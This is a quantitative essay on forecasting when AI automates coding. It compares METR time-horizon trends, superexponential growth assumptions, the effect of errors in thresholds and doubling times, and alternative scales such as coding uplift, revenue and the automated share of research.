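Most of the growth comes near the end. The horizon grows about 96-fold with each halving of the time left before it becomes infinite. It goes from 15 minutes to 24 hours in the first 22.5 months, to about 2,300 hours in the next 11, and to about 220,000 hours in less than six more. The table shows the results for other values of *d*, with the same start and first doubling.

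| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to 20,000 hours | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 168 months | never |
| Same length | 73 months | never |
| 5% shorter | 51 months | 90 months |
| 8% shorter | 42 months | 56 months |
| 10% shorter | 37 months | 45 months |
| 20% shorter | 22 months | 22.5 months |

Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that doublings all take the same time, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 40%, 50% and 10%. These probabilities exclude the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which the forecasters added separately, so the "exponential" version of their forecast also accelerates.

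The AI Futures Model calls *d* the "doubling difficulty growth factor" and applies it to effective compute instead of months. Each doubling of the time horizon takes *d* times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the last. The median estimate of *d* is 0.92. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the 45 months in the example correspond to a 5,600-fold increase. If companies can no longer expand as quickly, the horizon becomes infinite later, but at the same level of effective compute.

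Titotal points out that *t*₁/(1 − *d*) includes neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. With the same doubling times, even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the threshold a trillion years, AI would still reach the threshold within 45 months. A Reddit user ran the forecasters' simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and SC still had a median date of 2035.

The AI Futures Project replied that the doubling time should depend on the horizon rather than the date. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon and each doubling is faster than the last, doublings must have taken longer at shorter horizons. On the project's curve, the horizon would take about 160 years to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. This reply answers the objection, but it means forecasters have to know how fast the horizon doubles at each length, including lengths no AI has reached.

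### Whether longer tasks get easier to add

The main argument that each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the last is that long projects rely on skills that apply to tasks of any length. Someone with a months-long task breaks it into parts, attempts one, and then moves on, tries again or changes the plan. This takes planning, a sense of which directions are promising, and the ability to notice and correct mistakes. Lifland argues that extending the horizon from one minute to two depends mostly on specialized knowledge, which an AI has to acquire piece by piece, while extending it from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mostly on these general skills. Better planning helps with every long task, so he expects progress at long horizons to be more sudden.

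This argument has to assume that AI can eliminate the last few mistakes about as easily as the earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that an AI makes serious mistakes at a steady rate, catches most of them, and fails a task at the first one it misses. Its horizon is then inversely proportional to the share of mistakes it misses, so cutting that share from 10% to 5% doubles the horizon, and cutting it to 2.5% doubles it again. If the share starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a month, the first doubling takes five months, the second takes two and a half, and the horizon is infinite after ten months. If the share instead halves every five months, the horizon doubles every five months and never becomes infinite.

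The shortage of training data for long tasks is a reason to doubt that time horizons can become infinite in finite time. Titotal notes that short tasks have many more examples and tutorials than long ones. An amateur might get through a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job takes years of experience. The AI Futures Project itself observed in 2025 that AIs trained mostly on very short tasks, because these are cheap and easy to grade. A billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play, and no company can have an AI practice founding a business a billion times a day. People learn from far fewer examples, so AIs may need better ways of learning before their planning skills carry over as easily as people's do.

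The size of the effect is also mostly a guess. If each doubling is 10% easier than the last, going from one working month to two takes about 37% less progress than going from one working day to two. Titotal saw no measurement behind such figures. Lifland estimated the difficulty of doublings from his own coding experience, and expected them to become much easier only at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. By that standard, the project's formula shortens the doublings too much at low horizons compared with high ones. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was as simple.

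Even if the time horizon eventually becomes infinite, that would not prove that doublings are already getting easier. The horizon could grow exponentially up to 100 years and then jump to infinity when AI masters the last planning skill it lacks. If AC required only a one-year horizon, the jump would come too late to speed up its arrival. Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, but he thinks a gradual acceleration is more likely.

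Slower growth in computing power could also outweigh easier doublings. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in the time horizon has been proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, the paper's model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

### Many curves fit the same data

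Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's early 2025 data. The first used the *AI 2027* formula, and in the fit each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last. The second accelerates but never becomes infinite. The curves fitted the 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

He then drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data to trust, but he endorsed none of them. The table shows when each curve reaches the SC thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland chose.

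| Curve | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*: 10% shorter, plus faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling time at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, never infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling time at the 2019–2025 pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

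The first two curves rose much too fast. METR's last published 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, for an AI released in April 2026, but both curves reach 250 hours around the middle of that year. The second curve is so steep partly because of the coding bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research.

Without any research speedup, the 10% formula gives a horizon of 2.4 hours thirteen months after March 2025, which is closer to 3.1 hours than the 1.9 hours given by a constant 4.5-month doubling time. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months matches 3.1 hours almost exactly. The comparison is rough because METR also changed its tasks during the period. It gives no reason to prefer shrinking doubling times to a constant pace slightly faster than the forecasters assumed.

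Past data don't distinguish the 10% formula from a constant doubling time either. GPT-4 had an 80% horizon of about a minute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 23 months later, had one of 15 minutes. The 10% formula, run backward, and a constant doubling time of six months both put 23 months between those horizons.

### A faster trend or an accelerating one

AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change in METR's time horizon, whose growth became 40% faster in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 data, estimates that the doubling time fell from seven months to roughly three and a half, raising annual growth from about threefold to about tenfold.

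A single speedup like this means the horizon reaches later milestones sooner, but it never makes the horizon infinite. If the doubling time drops from seven months to three and a half and stays there, after two years the horizon is about ten times as long as it would otherwise have been. Superexponential growth requires the doubling time to keep falling, for example to 3.2 months, then 2.8, then 2.6.

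Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 by fitting eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, to each of four measures of AI capability. The measures included ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then repeated this with more data. For the three measures that had accelerated, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test favors a one-time change without ruling out continuing acceleration.

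Later ECI scores also seemed at first to rise at a new constant pace. Epoch AI described the best scores since September 2024 as rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year. The pace was just under 15 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and the same from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 was above that line, but a single jump could be another one-time gain.

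Even a lasting acceleration in ECI would not be good evidence for easier doublings. The AI Futures Project expects ECI to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, because ECI does not measure tasks by human time. Only the time horizon is supposed to become infinite. Kokotajlo therefore leaned against reading the 2024 speedup as the start of superexponential growth, since other benchmarks had sped up too. He thought it was more likely caused by companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. They could not keep increasing it that fast once it made up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to slow toward its old rate. *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar explanation and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

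A fall in the number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon would be better evidence that doublings are shrinking. That had not clearly happened by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 3.5 doublings longer than GPT-5's, and its ECI score was 16 to 19 points higher, depending on the version of the index. That is 4.6 to 5.4 points per doubling, close to the 4.5 to 5 points when Epoch launched the index.

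Measuring more time horizons will not settle the question quickly by itself. Starting from 40 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026, the horizon would reach about 400 hours after a year if the doubling time stayed constant, and about 580 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The difference is half a doubling, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates for the strongest AIs. After two years, the horizons would be about 4,000 and 55,000 hours. That difference would be obvious if METR could measure it, but tasks that long would take people years to complete. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have basically given up measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters needed to know whether horizons were heading to infinity.

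### Where AI and human success curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human contractors. METR's curve gives people a 50% horizon *h*ₚ and a slope *β*ₚ, and an AI a horizon *h*ₐ and a slope *β*ₐ. The two success rates are equal at the length *t* where

(*t*/*h*ₐ)^*β*ₐ = (*t*/*h*ₚ)^*β*ₚ

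Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives

ln *t* = (*β*ₐ ln *h*ₐ − *β*ₚ ln *h*ₚ) / (*β*ₐ − *β*ₚ)

For GPT-5, *h*ₐ was 137 minutes and *β*ₐ about 0.82. For the contractors, *h*ₚ was 98 minutes and *β*ₚ about 0.55. The contractors' success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so the curves cross at about four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more reliable on tasks shorter than that, and the contractors were more reliable on longer ones.

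This crossing point can become infinite much more easily than METR's horizon. If the AI's slope falls to match the human slope, the denominator is zero and the curves never cross. This can happen even if the AI fails more often on longer tasks, as long as people's success rate falls just as steeply. METR's 50% horizon would become infinite only if the AI's success rate stopped falling with task length.

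The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A statistical comparison that penalizes extra parameters favored a hyperbola over an exponential for the crossing point, 99% to 1%. For METR's 50% horizon, it slightly favored the exponential, 55% to 45%. These results leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and are sensitive to which models the analysis includes. If the hyperbola continued, AI would beat METR's contractors on tasks of every length in September 2026.

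In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same slope as the contractors, which put the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. But a modest change in the human results would shorten it by a factor of 12 billion. If people with better incentives could complete half of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's curve, it would be 36 minutes.

A flatter slope does not always indicate progress, because failures on short tasks also flatten the curve. Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable on short tasks than OpenAI's best model at the time. An AI can therefore move its crossing point toward infinity partly by getting worse at easy work. The projected dates are less sensitive to the human results than the crossing point is. The hyperbola gives December 2026 if contractors succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they succeed on 80%.

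Beating these contractors on paper was not enough to automate real jobs, since even the AIs of November 2026 fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. The crossing point does show how quickly a time horizon defined relative to people could become infinite, but we could infer little about AC from it unless those people were motivated professionals.

### How much the assumption moves AC

METR found that changing *d* alone moved the AI Futures Model's date for AC from 2028 to 2049. The model's assumption that growth in compute will slow amplifies the difference. If doublings shrink, most of the increase in time horizon happens while compute is still growing quickly, whereas otherwise much of it is left for the slower years. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine *d* precisely.

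The effect is smaller with other settings. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that making each doubling equally difficult delayed AC by five years, to 2034, with his other estimates unchanged. With the recent doubling time of about four months, AC arrived in 2030 even if each doubling was equally difficult. Both dates assume the same threshold for AC, though he thought it might have to change, because an exponential trend would never produce an AI that beats people at tasks of every length.

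Early dates for automated research do not depend entirely on an infinite horizon. Kwa's simpler model leaves out time horizons and superexponential growth, but its median date for 99% automation of AI research is still late 2032, because compute and algorithms keep improving and AI takes over a growing share of the research. Someone who rejects the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last therefore has a reason to doubt AC in 2027 or 2028, but needs a further argument, such as a lasting slowdown in compute, to forecast it for the 2040s.

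## How errors in the threshold move the date

Lifland's threshold for AC was 125 times Kokotajlo's, yet switching from one to the other moved the AI Futures Model's date by only 14 months. One reason is that the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so even a large error may move the date by only a year or two. An error in the doubling time can move it much further, because it affects every doubling between the present horizon and the threshold.

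### Errors in the threshold and the doubling time

With a constant doubling time, AI reaches the threshold *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months from now. Suppose the true threshold is *k* times the forecaster's *T*. Since log₂(*kT*/*H*) equals log₂(*T*/*H*) + log₂ *k*, the milestone arrives later than forecast by

delay = *D* × log₂ *k*

Neither *T* nor *H* appears in this formula, so a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by the same amount whether the threshold is a day or a century. Overestimating the present horizon by a factor of *k* causes the same delay, because *T* and *H* affect the date only through their ratio.

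| Error in the threshold | Doublings | *D* = 3.6 months | *D* = 4 months | *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 12 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 24 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 36 months | 40 months | 70 months |

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a tenfold error in the horizons would move a milestone's arrival by only about two years at a doubling time of seven months. At the November 2026 pace, the same error would move it by one year.

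If the doubling time is wrong by *e* months, the date is wrong by *e* times the number of doublings still to go. Kwa and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to show how this differs from an error in the horizon. o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one month. At 218 days per doubling, AI with a one-month horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1. Halving o1's horizon would add one doubling and delay that date by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by another 4.8 years.

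The further away a threshold is, the more a given percentage error in the doubling time moves the date. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, one-month AI is about two doublings away, so a doubling time 20% longer than assumed delays it as much as raising the threshold by a third. The same error is equivalent to multiplying a 2,000-hour threshold by 2.2, and Lifland's 250,000-hour threshold by almost six.

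### Published estimates

Lifland and Jurkovic each gave an interval for the threshold in their 2025 forecast of a superhuman coder. Lifland's 80% interval, one month to 1,200 years, covers 13.8 doublings, which would take a little over five years at 4.5 months each. Jurkovic's narrower interval, 16 to 4,000 hours, covers eight doublings, or three years at the same rate.

Their interval for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland's median threshold of ten years was 16.3 doublings above the starting horizon of 15 minutes, so reaching it would take 41 months at the fast end of that interval and 147 months at the slow end. A less than fourfold range in the doubling time therefore moved the date by almost nine years, while a 14,400-fold range in the threshold moved it by five. For Jurkovic, the doubling time moved the date by about five and a half years and the threshold moved it by about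 three.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his AC threshold from three years to one, which moves the simple formula's date about six months earlier. In the same AI Futures Project update, he shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes was 12.3 doublings short of three years, so this change has a larger effect, about a year and a half. Together, the two changes move the formula's date about two years earlier. His published median moved by only about a year and a half, probably in part because his model already assumed that doublings would get faster.

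### Errors in the present horizon

Measurement errors move the date less. METR considers its choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size moves the date by less than four months either way.

METR also checked smaller sources of error, using Claude Opus 4.6 as its main example. Leaving out the tasks it had made public cut the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done very well on the public RE-Bench problems. A difference of that size moves the date by 2.7 months.

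To correct for errors in the human times, METR added more random errors to them, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to times without errors. This lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Making both corrections lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes, which would delay a forecast by a little over four months. METR warns that the correction for human times is very uncertain and that the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

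Such corrections can also change the doubling time, because they tend to lower the newest AIs' horizons more than the older ones'. METR's last published 50% horizon on its old tasks was 17.4 hours, eight doublings above GPT-4's. If the true figure were 36% lower and GPT-4's were right, there would have been only 7.4 doublings in the same period, so each would have taken 9% longer. The longer doubling time would add less than a month to the delay for one-month AI and about four months for a threshold of 250,000 hours.

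### Gaps between milestones

Subtracting one crossing date from another gives the gap between two milestones with thresholds *T*₁ and *T*₂:

gap = *D* × log₂(*T*₂/*T*₁)

The gap between two milestone dates doesn't depend on the present horizon, and an error that multiplies both thresholds by the same factor doesn't change it. Suppose AC requires a horizon of 2,000 hours and a later milestone requires 20,000. With a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, AC arrives in the summer of 2028 and the later milestone a year after that. If real work is five times as demanding as the forecaster allowed, both thresholds rise fivefold and both dates slip by about eight months, so the gap is still a year. But if the doubling time is seven months, the gap grows to almost two years.

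Errors that affect every AI's horizon, such as those caused by an unusually easy set of tasks, also largely cancel when METR estimates the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues therefore had more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any particular AI's horizon. This helps forecasters date distant milestones, because those dates depend heavily on the slope.

A forecaster who guesses the two thresholds separately may make different errors in each. Let *σ* be the typical error in each threshold, in doublings, and *ρ* the correlation between the two errors. Each date is then typically wrong by *Dσ*, and the gap by

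*Dσ* √(2(1 − *ρ*))

The gap between the AC and TED-AI dates is more certain than the dates themselves only if the correlation between their errors is above one half. If the errors are unrelated, the gap is about 40% less certain than the dates. Errors in converting METR's tasks into real work probably affect both dates alike. An error about how well AI must use a computer screen mainly affects the TED-AI date, so it changes the gap.

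### When the doubling time changes

If each doubling takes *d* times as long as the last, a threshold error costs less or more depending on how far away the threshold is. Let *n* be the number of doublings to the forecaster's threshold and *m* = log₂ *k* the number of doublings by which it is too low. The delay is

*D* × *d*^*n* × (1 − *d*^*m*) / (1 − *d*)

The table shows how much later than predicted a milestone arrives if its threshold was set ten times too low. The calculation starts from a 40-hour horizon, with the first doubling taking 3.6 months.

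| Forecaster's threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 2,000 hours | 6 months | 12 months | 23 months |
| 250,000 hours | 3 months | 12 months | 45 months |

With Lifland and Jurkovic's 15-minute starting horizon and 4.5-month initial doubling time, Lifland's threshold interval corresponds to a five-year range of dates if the doubling time stays constant. The range narrows to 13 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and widens to 25 years if each takes 10% more.

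Shrinking doubling times also limit how far an extreme error in the threshold can move the date. If no finite horizon corresponds to AC, as Lifland and colleagues think possible, AI would never reach the threshold with a constant doubling time. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, starting from the November 2026 figures, AI would reach an infinite horizon 20 months after a 2,000-hour one.

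Forecasts that assume shrinking doubling times are therefore less sensitive to errors in the threshold, but they depend on getting the curve right. In the AI Futures Project's comparison of its models, the old *AI 2027* time-horizon model with median settings gives January 2027 for a superhuman coder if growth is superexponential and September 2028 if it is exponential. By the simple formula, at 4.5 months per doubling, a 22-fold error in the threshold would move the date by the same 20 months.

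### When one milestone speeds up the next

So far, an error in AC's threshold has affected only AC. If AI speeds up AI research, the error also affects the milestones that follow. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and horizons have now reached that length.

Suppose progress becomes *s* times as fast when AC arrives. If AC is *n*₁ doublings away and a later milestone *n*₂, the later one arrives after

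*D* × (*n*₁ + (*n*₂ − *n*₁)/*s*)

If AC needs *m* more doublings than forecast, it arrives *D* × *m* months late. The later milestone is delayed by *D* × *m* × (1 − 1/*s*), even if the forecaster had its threshold right, because the faster progress starts later. For example, if AC needs 8,000 hours instead of 2,000, it arrives about seven months late at 3.6 months per doubling. A milestone at 20,000 hours then arrives more than five months late if AC brings a fourfold speedup, but its date does not change if there is no speedup.

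The link is tighter in the AI Futures Model, where the time horizon no longer matters once AC arrives. Later progress depends mainly on research taste and on how efficiently AI does the coding, so a delay to AC delays everything after it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AC medians about a year and a half earlier, and their TED-AI medians moved by about as much, although the update lists only minor changes to the later part of the model.

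Errors in the date of AC and in the gap after it may also be related. In 17% of the model's December 2025 simulations, better research taste alone would make progress accelerate at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The share was 35% among simulations in which SC arrived in 2027, so early dates tended to go with short gaps. Kokotajlo was unsure this was right. If AC came late, companies would have far more computing power by then, and progress after AC might be extremely fast. A late AC would then tend to go with a short gap, and the two errors would partly offset each other in the dates of later milestones.

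Changes in how much AI is assumed to speed up research have moved published dates more than revised estimates of the time horizon have. In May 2025, Lifland moved the median of the time-horizon method 18 months later, to February 2029. About 13 of those months came from better modeling of diminishing returns to research. In December 2025, with his median settings, the new model's date for SC was December 2031, five years later than the old model's. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before SC, and about one to revised parameters, mostly for the growth of the time horizon. The other two come from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and from counting the compute that experiments need.

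### METR's 2025 sensitivity analysis

Kwa and colleagues tested how much errors in their data and methods could move the date of one-month AI. For each source of error, they changed the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date. They resampled the tasks, the AIs' runs and the AIs themselves, and tried ten combinations of settings for fitting the curves. They also multiplied each task's human time by a random factor that reflected how much people's times vary.

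The limited set of tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty. With all sources combined, the 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. It was that narrow because the data made a doubling time much longer than eight months look unlikely.

Using only AIs from 2024 and 2025 made the date about two and a half years earlier, a bigger change than the width of the interval. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this faster trend because it rested on seven AIs. It has since proved more accurate, and METR's November 2026 figures give a date in the summer of 2027, about a year before the interval begins. OpenAI's o3, the best AI in the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes, 6.5 doublings short of one month. Those doublings take 3.7 years if each takes 207 days, as in the paper, but just under two years if each takes 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had said that most of their actual uncertainty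 came from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which the analysis left out.

The slope also matters more than the starting point in METR's simpler model, which forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Going from 50% to 99% of tasks requires about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of METR's range for the slope, and more than 200 million times as much at the slow end. At the fast end, starting from 25% instead of 50% makes the requirement only about five times as large. When METR tested the model, the slope and diminishing returns to research had the largest effects on the date.

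### Which errors matter most

The table compares how plausible errors affect the dates of a near and a far milestone, starting from a 40-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time. The near milestone is one-month AI, about 7 months away. The far milestone requires a horizon of ten working years, Lifland's 2025 median for an SC, and is about 32 months away if we ignore the difference between 50% and 80% reliability. The errors are listed from largest to smallest effect on the far milestone. An error in the starting horizon shifts both dates by the same number of months, but it ranks last for the far milestone and second for one-month AI.

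| Source of error | Assumed error | One-month AI (167 hours) | Ten-year horizon (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Returns to 7 months | 7 months later | 30 months later |
| Threshold | 120 times too high or too low | None, fixed by definition | 25 months either way |
| Growth curve | Each doubling 10% shorter or longer | Less than half a month either way | 10 months earlier or 16 later |
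| Research speedup | Progress twice as fast after one-month AI | None | 12 months earlier |
| Starting horizon | Twice too high or too low | 4 months either way | 4 months either way |

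## Coding speed-up, revenue, automated share and training loss as scales

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of AC by estimating the time horizon it would require. That month, Lifland and colleagues wrote that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does, and people who disagreed about how fast the horizon would accelerate could get vastly different dates. They kept the method but added two other scales, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Other researchers have used as scales the share of AI research that AI can do, or how well AI predicts text.

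A finite horizon may not be enough for AC, partly because an AC also has to do the kinds of coding that METR's tasks mostly leave out. An AI might have a horizon of a century on METR's tasks and still need engineers for the other coding.

### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. At an uplift of 2x, engineers finish in one week what would take them two weeks without AI. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus 1, which measures AI's contribution, grows exponentially. Useless AI has an uplift of 1, so its contribution is 0. Going from 1.1x to 1.2x doubles the contribution, from 0.1 to 0.2.

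Let *u* be the present uplift, *U* the uplift at AC, and *D* the time in which the contribution doubles. Then

months to AC = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months for AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1. That contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates put AC in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

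A threshold of 20x is plausible even though an AC only has to match human coders who have no AI, because uplift describes engineers and AI working together. By the time AI can do the hardest coding tasks well enough to replace people, it should do the easier ones far faster than people can. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32x at AC. Lifland and colleagues expect the true figure to be somewhat lower, because AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks and the model does not account for this.

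Using 32x instead of 20x delays AC by only three and a half months, whereas Kokotajlo's and Lifland's time-horizon thresholds were seven doublings apart. The present uplift is much harder to estimate than the threshold. The table changes only the present uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers.

| Present uplift | Basis | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's study | April 2030 |
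| 1.2x | High end of METR's study | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labor | August 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR's figures are probably too low, and METR itself thinks so, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The study also came out in February, and if AI's contribution doubles every five months, an uplift of 1.2x then becomes about 1.5x by August.

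The 4x figure is the geometric mean of estimates from Anthropic's employees, who could not observe how fast they would have worked without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is skeptical of it, since a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect automation much sooner. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall AI progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research thinks it would be enough for engineers and researchers to work about five times as fast.

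Evidence from later in the year makes a high uplift more plausible. Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that METR's October assessment found progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and that METR guessed AI caused most of the increase. If Redwood Research's conversion is right, a doubling caused entirely by AI means that people at Anthropic were working about five times as fast. Starting from 5x in October, Kokotajlo's other numbers give AC in September 2027. However, Davidson notes that the gain could come from AI doing better research instead of faster coding, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

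The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, measured as the uplift above 1x, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. Part of that jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's version of ECI. After correcting for this, Lifland and colleagues got a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

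If employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still right, because the factor cancels out. If they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, the estimate will be too short. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, his date would be November 2027 instead of May 2028.

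A steady doubling time may not last. Halstead suggested that AI's reliability and honesty could hold back uplift if they improve more slowly than its technical skill. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the main constraint at Anthropic by June 2026. Uplift would grow more slowly if reviewers could not keep up with AI-written code.

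The full AI Futures Model makes the opposite adjustment by setting the ceiling of its S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do above 100%, so AI can do every task at some finite level of capability. Uplift minus 1 grows almost exponentially when AC is far away and faster as AC gets closer. The forecaster enters the present uplift, its doubling time, and a setting for how much harder the hardest coding tasks are than the rest. From these, the model calculates the capability level at which AI alone can replace the human coders.

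That level can also be expressed as an ECI score. Lifland and colleagues assumed that ECI stood at 161 in August and was rising by 15 points a year. Kokotajlo's 21 months then correspond to about 27 points, which puts AC at an ECI of about 188. Epoch's 2025 conversion formula gives a similar score of about 192 for a horizon of one working year, which was the threshold Kokotajlo had used in April.

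### Revenue

Lifland and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to ECI. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or doubled for every 4.5. To estimate when AC will arrive, a forecaster guesses the leading developer's revenue at that point and finds the matching ECI score.

Suppose the guess is that AC arrives when revenue reaches 30 times today's level. That is 22 ECI points away, or about 18 months at 15 points a year. If the right figure is 60 times, AC arrives less than four months later. Linking revenue to ECI instead of the calendar lets the forecast account for slower data center construction or for AI speeding up AI research.

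Revenue is a weak scale for capability because it depends on much more than capability. A company can earn more from the same model by moving computing power from research to serving customers or by raising its profit margin. Customers may also take years to reorganize their work around a model that is already good enough, and competition may force prices down. Lifland and colleagues mention the allocation of computing power and profit margins, and add that revenue might not grow exponentially with ECI even if both stayed constant.

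They used judgment to adjust their estimates for these problems. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow and used a median rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, revenue would take 23 months to reach 30 times today's level, compared with 18 months at tenfold.

Revenue is also a poor measure of automation inside the company. A company could use an AC to write its own code before selling the AC to customers. It could also earn enormous sums from customer service and office work while still needing its programmers.

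Each forecaster combined the three methods and gave uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for AC from all three, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate measurements, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they rely on the same model of AI research. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, although Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his. Their 80% intervals for AC were still wide, from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

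### The share of AI research that AI can do

Thomas Kwa's forecasting model, which METR published in February 2026, uses the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa wanted to avoid time horizons because he thought forecasters could estimate more direct measures, such as uplift, with less uncertainty.

In his model, the share *f* depends on effective compute, *E*:

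*f* = σ(*v*(ln *E* − ln *E*₅₀))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve used for ECI, *E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises. Kwa put 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. A higher 1/*v* means AI needs more effective compute for the same increase in automation.

By the model's speed-up formula, 1/(1 − *f*), a 20-fold speed-up requires a share of 95% and a 100-fold speed-up requires 99%. The two shares look close, but the effective compute required for them is very different. Rearranging the formula gives

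*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*E*/*E*₅₀)^*v*

The left side is 19 when *f* is 95% and 99 when *f* is 99%, a ratio of 5.2. With 1/*v* = 3, effective compute has to grow by 5.2 cubed, or about 140 times. Kwa assumed that in early 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, going from 95% to 99% takes almost two years.

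| Share of tasks | Speed-up of human work | Effective compute, relative to 50% | Time from 50% at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1 | none |
| 90% | 10x | 730 | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 20x | 6,900 | 3.4 years |
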